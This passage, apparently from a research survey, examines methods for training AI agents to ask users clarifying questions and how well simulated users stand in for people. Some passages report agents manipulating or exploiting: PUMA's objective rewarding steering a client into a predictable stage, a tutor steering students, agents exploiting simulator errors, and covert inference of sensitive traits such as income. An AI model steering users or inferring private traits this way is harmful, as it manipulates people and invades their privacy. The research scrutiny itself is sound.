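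PUMA uses untrained language models to predict how a client would respond to each possible action. It chooses the action a with the lowest value of

G(a) = E[H(belief about the client's next stage)] + E[−log p(next reply)]

where p is highest for the replies that the counsellor would like to hear. The first term favours informative actions and the second favours progress. With a fixed user type, minimising the first term would be the same as maximising expected information gain. With a changing one, the agent can also reduce its uncertainty by pushing the client into a stage that is easy to predict. Wan and colleagues' entropy-trained tutor did something similar by steering every student towards hands-on work.

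The published percentages are consistent with a test on 29 clients. With Qwen3-8B, 22 of them reached the preparation stage under PUMA, compared with 15 under the best competing counsellor. When Luo and colleagues removed the scoring rule, 18 reached it. They didn't remove the rule's uncertainty term alone, so its progress term could account for the whole difference of four clients. PUMA's belief identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the answer to a single long prompt, at 66.7%.

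### Training on the better question or conversation

Information gain can also select training examples. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, had Llama 2-Chat 7B play Twenty Questions with a known list of eight candidates. The model proposed questions and worked out the answer for each candidate. Questions that split the list evenly, for an information gain of one bit, were used as good examples, and those that gained less than 0.8 bits were used as bad ones.

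They then trained the model on 55,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. On one test set, success rose from 56.7% to 68.9%, and the average successful game took 5.2 questions instead of 7.1. Training the model to imitate only the good questions lowered success to 46.6%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 90 games, so the gain in success is less certain than the drop in the number of questions.

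This method is close to a belief reward because it scores individual questions by information gain, but it uses the scores to choose examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. It averages over all the candidate items, so it can score a question without being given the hidden one. This requires a complete list of candidates, which nobody has for personal preferences.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) avoids the list by scoring conversations against an ideal answer. GPT-4 receives a persona and a request, such as one for a pasta recipe, and writes the ideal answer for that person. A Mistral 7B model without access to the persona then holds ten conversations with the simulated user, each up to three turns long. The conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable becomes a training example, and the process repeats with the improved model. After two rounds,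 a judge preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

The score is almost a belief reward. The turn-by-turn rises in the ideal answer's log probability add up to its final value minus its starting value, and the starting value is the same for all ten conversations because they begin with the same request. The conversation that STaR-GATE selects therefore also has the highest total belief reward, as long as nothing is clipped or discounted. The original model does the scoring throughout, which prevents the drift that worried Li and colleagues. STaR-GATE doesn't credit questions individually, so the model also learns to imitate any pointless ones in the selected conversation.

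*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also trains on the worst of the ten conversations. The model first learns to imitate the best ones, then trains with DPO on pairs of best and worst, with separate weights for the questions and the final answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the untrained model.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 73.8% | 77.8% |
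| DPO without imitation first | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| TO-GATE | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The "9.32% improvement" in TO-GATE's abstract is the gap in percentage points between TO-GATE and STaR-GATE on Mistral. On Gemma the gap is 3.74 points. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 conversations, which gives each gap a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so only the Mistral gain is clearly more than chance. Dou and Liu average over both orders in which the answers were shown to the judge. This matters because, on Mistral, the judge preferred STaR-GATE's answers 82% of the time in one order and 66% in the other.

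DPO without imitation did worse than imitation here, whereas Mazzaccara and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from the preference pairs. Mazzaccara and colleagues paired single questions asked at the same point in a game. The pairs here were whole conversations, which may differ in every question, and DPO makes the good questions in the losing conversation less likely along with the bad ones. If that explains the result, scoring each turn should help, but Dou and Liu didn't test this.

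### Taking a finished profile apart

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a complete user profile instead of sampled conversations. In the first stage, Gemini 2.0 sorts the details of a film profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. It then removes the details one at a time, most specific first, until the profile is empty. In one example, it removes the user's lukewarm view of animated musicals, then their favourite directors, their taste in humour, and finally their preferred genres.

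In the second stage, Gemma 7B learns to reverse the process by taking a partial profile and generating the question that would restore the next detail. The training examples supply the right question at every step, so training doesn't have to work out which questions deserve credit.

The researchers then had the model question a simulated user up to ten times and compared the reconstructed profile with the true one. Training raised the overlap in wording from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures that run from 0 to 1. The model also learned to ask about genre and era before special effects and atmosphere.

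The only comparison was with the same model before training. That baseline is easy to beat on this test because the profiles use recurring headings, such as genres, directors and themes, and the trained model had seen thousands of questions based on them. A fixed questionnaire covering those headings might reconstruct the profiles just as well. Nothing in the training specifically favours questions whose answers would distinguish one user from another. Overlap in wording also doesn't show whether the system could recommend a better film.

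### Predicting preferences the agent never asked about

Pep, a method from Bose and colleagues, uses complete profiles of other users to learn which preferences tend to go together. For instance, someone worried about whether a medicine is safe probably also wants reassurance more than clinical detail. Pep then asks a new user five questions, predicts their whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

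A profile rates criteria such as formality or the use of examples from 1 to 5. Each problem has 20 to 30 possible criteria, but a typical user cares about only two to four. Pep predicts the rating v for criterion c by linear regression:

v_c = β_c · z + noise

The vector z records which criteria the user has rated and what ratings they gave. Pep learns the weights β_c in advance, with a measure of their uncertainty, so it can calculate how much each remaining question would improve its predictions. The whole model has about 10,000 parameters. Bose and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed number of user types, updated by Bayes' rule, but the regression did better.

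In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Pep first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. It then asks the user who does about humour, real-world examples and storytelling, and the user who doesn't about formal definitions, structure and completeness.

Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, each with 50 simulated users. A score of 0 means the answer suited the user no better than one written without knowledge of their preferences, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written from their true profile.

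| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Same model trained with GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Pep beat the agent trained with reinforcement learning by 12 points, but that agent received only an outcome reward. The result is evidence against training a questioner on outcomes alone, not against belief rewards.

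The agent may have lost because it made poor predictions rather than because it asked bad questions. In three of the four domains, it did worse than a method that asks nothing and assumes that every user has average preferences. The agent had to predict the profile itself, while Pep used a regression fitted to complete profiles. Feeding the agent's questions and the users' replies into Pep's regression would separate the effect of its questions from the effect of its predictions.

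Bose and colleagues report that Pep needs three to five times fewer interactions than the trained agent, and that in two domains the agent couldn't match Pep's one-question performance even after 15 questions. In those domains, though, most of Pep's lead after five questions came from average preferences, which alone beat the agent's five-question score by 11 and 17 points. Pep's five questions added another 5 or 6.

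Pep gained very little from choosing its questions well. It closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the true one when it chose its questions, and 21% when it picked them at random. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, the best selection rule beat random choice by only 0.01 in each domain. Most of the benefit of asking came from the correlations, which let Pep learn something about many criteria from almost any answer.

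Adapting to the user did not guarantee success either. On the mathematical problems, the GRPO agent asked every user the same five questions and got its best score, 76.2. On social problems, CollabLLM, a model trained to collaborate well over several turns, changed its next question in response to different answers 75% of the time but scored only 24.8.

It's unclear where the weights for a new problem's criteria come from. Bose and colleagues held out 20% of the problems for testing, but each regression is specific to one criterion, and few criteria recur from one problem to the next. If the weights come from other users' profiles for that same problem, Pep would need a fresh survey before it could help with a new kind of request.

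### A comparison that would decide the matter

None of the papers discussed here compares a belief reward with any of these alternatives on the same task. Auzina and colleagues came closest by testing their agent on the STaR-GATE data, but they compared it only with other agents trained on Twenty Questions, not with one trained by STaR-GATE.

Pep's setting would make a fair comparison fairly easy to build. Its regression could serve as the user model, and the belief reward for each question would be the rise in the log probability of the user's true profile. Every method would use the same base model to ask questions, the same regression to predict the profile and the same model to write the answer. The methods to compare would be:

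- random questions and the best fixed questionnaire
- questions chosen during the conversation by expected information gain
- training on the best and worst conversations, as in TO-GATE
- GRPO with the outcome reward alone
- GRPO with the outcome reward and a belief reward after each reply
- GRPO with the outcome reward and the same belief rewards, paid as a total at the end

Bose and colleagues' problems would make a poor task because random questions do nearly as well on them as carefully chosen ones. Researchers would first have to find preferences where the choice of question has a large effect, which they could check without training anything. To detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 85%, they would then need about 900 test users per method and several training runs of each method.

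If giving the belief reward after each reply worked no better than giving the total at the end, selecting whole conversations might be enough. If calculating which question to ask during the conversation worked as well as training with the belief reward, the reward's only remaining advantage would be speed. A developer could get the same speed by training a model to imitate the calculated questions, much as Mazzaccara and colleagues did.

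## Whether the results carry over from simulated users to people

Wan and colleagues used simulated users both to train and to test their agents. They list this as a limitation because the simulator's rewards may not match real people's preferences, and they plan to try the method on real conversations before running a study with people. Kong and colleagues also experimented only in simulated environments, and in Auzina and colleagues' Twenty Questions games a language model gave the answers. Nobody has shown that these agents, which learned to question language models, question people equally well.

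### Errors in the simulator become errors in the reward

A grounded belief reward depends on the simulator for both the replies that the user model reads and the assigned type, which training treats as the truth when it scores the belief. If the simulator plays a type wrongly, the agent earns reward for learning a pattern that real people don't follow.

Suppose that in the headache example, 0.8 of pregnant users and 0.2 of runners say yes in the simulator, but the real rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A user model fitted to the simulator still raises the probability of pregnancy to 0.8 after a yes. For real pregnant users, the log probability of pregnancy then changes by an average of 0.6 × 0.470 − 0.4 × 0.916 = −0.08, compared with 0.19 in the simulator. A real answer still contains a little information, but the user model updates on it so strongly that its estimates get worse on average. A test with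 the same simulator can't reveal this, because the test users answer at the same wrong rates as the training users.

### Swapping one simulator for another

Researchers can check for some of these errors by changing the simulator after training. Auzina and colleagues trained their 4B agent with answers from Qwen3-14B, then had two much larger models answer instead.

| Model that answers | Imitation-trained agent | Belief-trained agent | Difference |
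|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.3% | 35.7% | 22.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 31.2% | 13.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 37.6% | 21.2 points |

The belief-trained agent kept most of its skill, although its lead shrank noticeably with Qwen3-235B. Auzina and colleagues also turned off some software checks for this test, which may account for part of the change. They didn't include the agent trained on outcomes alone, so the table doesn't show whether the belief reward itself still helps after the swap.

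Kong and colleagues trained their InfoPO agent with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, then tested it with the stronger GPT-4.1. Its average score rose from 0.173 to 0.215 on τ²-Bench and from 0.480 to 0.502 on ColBench, but hardly changed on UserGym (0.552 to 0.558). In τ²-Bench the user can also change the shared database, so a more competent user prevents some failures that the agent didn't cause. Giving GPT-4o-mini better instructions also raised the τ²-Bench score, to 0.203. They report these changes of user only for InfoPO, so its lead over the other methods could have grown or shrunk.

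Both tests replace one language model with another. Developers train most of these models to be helpful assistants, so the models probably share habits that many people lack, such as answering fully and staying polite. These shared habits do little harm in Twenty Questions, where the answers are factual, but they matter more when the agent asks what someone likes.

### Real people in the customer's role

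In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, solved 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and solved 77.8% with the most favourable one.

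*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study with GPT-4o as the agent, 18 of the retail tasks, and about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The table compares how people and simulated users wrote. Zhou and colleagues' figures for simulated users are for GPT-4o.

| Share of user turns | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
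| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Asking a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

People's short replies matter most for a belief reward. A simulated user may give three details in answer to one question where a person gives only one, so an agent trained on the simulator has less reason to learn to ask follow-up questions. People also make more mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users.

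Tasks can also differ in difficulty between simulated users and people. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks by how often the agent had solved them in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks it had never solved in those runs, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. The selection method explains part of this difference, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. On tasks the agent had solved in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39% of the Americans. Selection explains this shortfall less easily, although each difficulty level contained just three tasks.

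The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With real users, the agent solved 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. If a user model is also less accurate for some dialects, a belief reward will teach the agent to ask questions that work best for the people the simulator imitates best.

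### Attempts at a more realistic simulator

Deng and colleagues fixed one unrealistic habit by having their simulated customer refuse to answer vague questions, but fixing many habits at once is harder. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into the instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Two groups of people compared with each other score 92.7 on the same measure.

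In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator called UserLM on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people.

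The drop could also mean that UserLM is confusing to talk to. It added demands that weren't in its instructions far more often than GPT-4o did. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it scored 62.0 for similarity to people, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. Invented demands would be a particular problem for a grounded reward, because if a simulated user states a preference that its assigned type lacks, the agent loses reward for believing it.

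Ordinary assistants have a different fault when they play users: they give in too easily. Naous and colleagues had each simulated user ask a question, then had the assistant admit uncertainty and suggest another subject. Playing the user, GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time, and UserLM did so 95% of the time. A tutor can more easily steer a simulated student that gives in like this.

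*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more encouraging evidence from 909 conversations between people and language models about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings). That may be good enough for rough comparisons of finished assistants. Training requires a more accurate simulator, because the agent keeps changing its behaviour to earn more reward, including by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

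### People with preferences of their own

In both τ-Bench studies, participants played a customer whose goal was already written down. They didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the hard part of answering a question about preferences.

In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and assistants with 1,856 conversations by simulated users. The 146 human participants described themselves, then used an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. People more often built a plan step by step, whereas simulated users tended to request a whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The conditions weren't identical, since the people had more varied tasks and talked to a wider range of assistants. But if people reveal what they want in stages, an agent's belief in the user's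 true type will rise later than it did in training.

These studies compare users, and none tests an agent trained with a belief reward. Such a test wouldn't need many people. Volunteers could fill in the fitness profile, the fixed rule would assign each a plan, and each would talk to one of Wan and colleagues' two advisers. With 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, about 70 people per adviser would be enough to detect the 19-point gap found with simulated users, and about 340 per adviser would be enough if the gap were half as large.

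The volunteers should also say whether the plan suits them, because people and automatic scores often disagree. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-Bench's automatic check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that had passed. Some of the people were probably mistaken, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right order in the database.

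### Types that change or don't fit the list

Wan and colleagues assume that each user has one of a few predefined types, which doesn't change. This is often reasonable over a short conversation, but an assistant that remembers people for months can't rely on it.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may come from people rating inconsistently.

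An assistant that assumes a user's type is fixed adapts slowly when the type changes. Suppose an assistant gives a user's old type a probability of 0.95, and a new reply is four times as likely from the only other type. Bayes' rule lowers the old type's probability to 0.83. If the assistant first allows for a 17.5% chance that the type has changed since the last conversation, the same reply lowers it to 0.49.

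HorizonBench tests language models on six months of conversations with simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The model has to choose the most suitable of five replies. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the reply that suited the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

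All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average, so change accounts for little of the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, which lowers every score.

In a further test on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. An assistant could get that sentence by asking whether the old preference still holds. But a belief reward will teach it to ask only if some simulated users change type during training, because asking is never rewarded if they all keep their types.

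A fixed list of types causes a separate error when a user fits none of them. A tutor whose user model includes only story lovers and hands-on students must divide all its probability between the two, even for a student who would rather study a diagram. Every sign that this student dislikes stories makes the tutor more confident that the student prefers hands-on work. Adding a category for everyone else would help only if training included students who belong in it.

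### The cost of answering

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse how much an assistant should ask when people fit their types loosely and dislike answering questions. In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences. Two types have opposite preferences on everything, but an individual departs from their type on each preference with probability p. The assistant asks about k preferences, guesses the rest, and gives the user a utility of

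U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences and the two types are equally common. If the assistant asks no questions, half its guesses are wrong on average and the expected utility is 5. After one question, it guesses that the other nine preferences match the answer, and each guess is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected utility is then 7.4 if p is 0.1, but only 4.7 if p is 0.4. So the assistant should ask one question if people mostly fit their type and none if they often don't. Further questions don't raise the expected utility in either case.

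The policy that is best on average can serve some users much worse than others. If 90% of users belong to one type and p is 0.1, the best policy on average is to ask nothing and treat everyone as the majority type. The assistant then gets nine out of ten preferences right for majority users and one out of ten for minority users. A belief reward with no penalty for questions would lead the assistant to ask, because the answer has an information gain of 0.15 nats. But if developers set the penalty to maximise average utility, as in this model, the assistant stops asking and minority users are worse off.

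Park and colleagues also used real preferences, taken from 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and penalized each question 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. An assistant that asks nothing and guesses that the person likes none of the ten makes two mistakes. Four questions carry a total penalty equal to 1.2 wrong guesses, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the average number of mistakes from two to below 0.8. They did, and asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As Park and colleagues gave more weight to the people with the worst results, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to ten.

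Nobody answered questions live in this experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when people get bored, misread a question or give up. The result also depends on an assumed penalty of 0.3, which is the same for every user. The belief-reward experiments depend on similar guesses. For example, Auzina and colleagues set a penalty per turn that makes a win worth 40 questions. That may suit a game, but few people would answer 40 questions to get a better dinner recipe.

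### Learning what people would rather keep private

Rewarding a model for learning about the user also rewards it for learning sensitive information. The invented profiles in Wan and colleagues' fitness task include health conditions and socioeconomic status. The reward formulas treat all evidence alike, so a question about income gets the same reward as one about hobbies if both separate the types equally well. Scoring the model's beliefs against the truth doesn't prevent this, because an accurate belief about someone's illness gets a higher reward than a mistaken one.

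An agent can also learn such traits without asking about them directly. Park and colleagues' assistant asks only about individual preferences, partly because users may not want to reveal their financial status. But when it aims to maximize average utility, its best policy is to infer the user's type from the answers. A user who would have refused to state their income may reveal it by answering seemingly harmless questions about holidays.

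Researchers have said little about these risks. Wan and colleagues ask for future work on privacy, transparency and bias, and warn that ungrounded rewards can produce controlling behaviour. Kong and colleagues write that more capable agents may raise privacy concerns if they infer sensitive information, and recommend safeguards and user oversight. Auzina and colleagues see no ethical concerns specific to their work worth highlighting at this stage. None of them reports how much sensitive information the trained agents collected, so the size of the problem is unknown.

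Defining types by the advice they call for could limit what the agent is rewarded for learning. Suppose a user with a headache is equally likely to be pregnant, to have a stomach ulcer, or to be a healthy runner. Paracetamol suits the first two, and ibuprofen suits the runner. If these are the three types, an agent that already knows the user must avoid ibuprofen receives a further log reward of 0.69 for finding out why. If the types are only "avoid ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen is fine", it receives nothing more.

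Developers could also reward only answers about details on an approved list, such as the one Kong and colleagues used to identify targeted questions. The list would have to be complete, since the agent would earn no belief reward for discovering a need the developers hadn't foreseen.

A stricter limit would subtract reward whenever the agent became more certain of a protected trait. This works badly when the right advice depends on that trait. The pregnant user in the headache example doesn't know about the danger, so she can't answer a general question about which medicines to avoid. To protect her, the agent has to ask whether she is pregnant, and a penalty for learning the answer would discourage it from asking.
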